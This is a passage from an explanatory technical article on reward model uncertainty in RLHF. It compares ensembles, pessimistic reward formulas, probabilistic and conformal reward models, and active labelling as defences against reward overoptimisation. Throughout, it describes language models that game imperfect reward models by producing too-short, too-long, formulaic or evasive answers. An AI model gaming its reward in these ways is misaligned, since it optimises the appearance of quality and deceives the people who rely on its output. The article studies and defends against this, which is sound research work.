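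On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pre-training each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared the choosing model's pre-training rated its choice too highly, while models with different pre-training rated it much lower. Comparing only models with the same pre-training would therefore have missed these errors.

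Ensembles with separate pre-training worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single reward models. Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues found faults that no ensemble removed, because all its members gave them high scores. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, while those trained for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

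The choice of true reward probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Coste and colleagues used the gold model's scores as the true reward, so if the gold model overrated long answers, the experiment couldn't register that bias as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences, in which a liking for length or a certain format can mislead every reward model in the same direction. They also inspected the resulting responses. Because they had trained their own automatic evaluator on the same preferences as the ensembles, they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as a second evaluator.

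Later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output heads reached a gold reward similar to that of three complete models. But this test also used a gold model, and sharing more of the network does not remove errors that the ensemble's members have in common.

### One formula for several rules

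The mean, the lowest reward and the variance penalty look like separate inventions. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, but who pays a price for moving away from it. If $\beta$ sets the price, the reward after the adversary's best move is

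$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

A very large $\beta$ makes any change too expensive and gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches 0, changes become free and the formula gives the lowest possible reward. If the believed distribution is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as $\beta$, so that the developer no longer has to tune the strength of the pessimism separately. The table applies each rule to the three responses above.

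| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Full formula, $\beta = 10$ | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Full formula, $\beta = 1$ | 3.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian version, $\beta = 1$ | 3.0 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| Lowest reward | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

With $\beta = 1$, the Gaussian version puts B below the lowest reward any model gave it, which is hard to justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this version for small ensembles, because five rewards are too few to estimate anything more detailed than a variance. Even the variance estimate is doubtful, since with five members it has a typical error of $\sqrt{2/4}$, or 71%. Optimisation can also exploit this error by favouring responses on which the five models happen to agree.

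Every rule in the table selects C. The adversary can only shift probability among rewards that already have some probability under the ensemble, and a reward of 1 has none. Hahami and colleagues present theory without experiments and state that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the real epistemic uncertainty.

### Newer sources of uncertainty

Some recent methods avoid the cost of an ensemble by training one reward model to output its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, have the model output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The preference probability is then an average over possible rewards:

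$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sigmoid}(z)\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2\right)$$

A mean difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 if both standard deviations are zero, and about 0.78 if $z$ has a standard deviation of 2. A larger standard deviation therefore increases the loss on pairs the model ranks correctly and reduces it on pairs it ranks wrongly, so training lowers $\sigma$ on the former and raises it on the latter.

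On RewardBench, this model was 84.2% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a standard reward model and 84.8% for the mean of an ensemble of five. This model's average uncertainty was higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat, while the ensemble's was about the same on all of them. In reinforcement learning with the standard reward model, the language model's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell. With the new reward model and an uncertainty penalty, the win rate rose for longer and reached a higher peak.

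The penalty has an odd property, though. Sun and colleagues don't subtract $\sigma$ itself. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses, and treat a large overlap as high uncertainty. For two responses with the same $\sigma$, the overlap is

$$e^{-(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, two responses with equal means have an overlap of 1. If one mean is 4 points higher, the overlap is 0.14. A response whose reward is far above all the others therefore gets a small penalty, even though an exploited error would also produce a sudden high reward. The penalty grows again once many recent responses have similar rewards.

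*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. In the paper's example, a reward model gives a concise, useful answer 8 and a wordy, repetitive one 20. The group mean is 9, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one gets +1.66.

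Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward. They use held-out examples to choose an interval from these quantiles that should contain the true reward 90% of the time, another use of conformal calibration. They convert the width of the interval into a noise variance and multiply the response's advantage by

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

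where $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ estimates the real variation in quality within the group. If it is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%. Pessimism would discourage the uncertain response, while this method makes training mostly ignore it. But the inflated reward of 20 still counts towards the group mean, so the useful answer still ends up below average.

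To test the intervals, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test examples with the lowest uncertainty under each method, then compared predicted with actual ratings on that half. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half | Deep ensemble | Best other method | Conformal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
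| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

These are good results for selecting reliable predictions on familiar data. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking, but their experiments measure only prediction. They leave a broader evaluation of reinforcement learning to future work and acknowledge that a severe shift during training could make the intervals less reliable.

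*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) tests a reinforcement learning method that reduces a reward when the members of an ensemble disagree or when human ratings vary widely. The method cut incidents of reward hacking by 93.6%, but these incidents took place in small grid worlds, where an ensemble can cover the possible situations far better than it can cover the possible answers to a question.

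Another option is to penalise atypical responses, whether or not several models agree about them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-$n$ sampling. It subtracts from the reward a multiple of an uncertainty estimate that should be small for the language model's typical responses and large for unusual ones. In principle this could catch response C, if long and evasive answers are unusual for the language model. It would also penalise unusually good answers, and would stop working if training made answers like C typical.

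*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that holding a language model closer to its starting behaviour while first training it on a fixed set of preferences can increase reward hacking once the model starts learning from its own new responses. Some methods use this constraint on the assumption that it makes later reinforcement learning safer.

### Choosing which preferences to check

Lowering a reward doesn't correct the reward model's mistake, but a new label can, if the developer requests one for the right response.

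In the workshop paper *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues (2025) use an energy score to identify preferences that look OOD during training. They send these to an oracle (a trusted source of feedback) and use the answers to update both the language model and the reward model. They report that the language model improved on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the reward model improved on RewardBench.

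Updating the reward model has an advantage over using a frozen ensemble, because a correction can carry over to similar responses. Using energy to flag pairs is less reassuring. If the energy is computed from the two rewards in the usual way, any pair containing response C has low energy because C's reward is high, so the pair would not be flagged. Ensemble disagreement would also miss such a pair.

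A developer can cover this gap by also checking a random sample of the highest-scoring responses, whatever their uncertainty. If 5% of the highest-scoring responses contain the same error, a person who checks 60 has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
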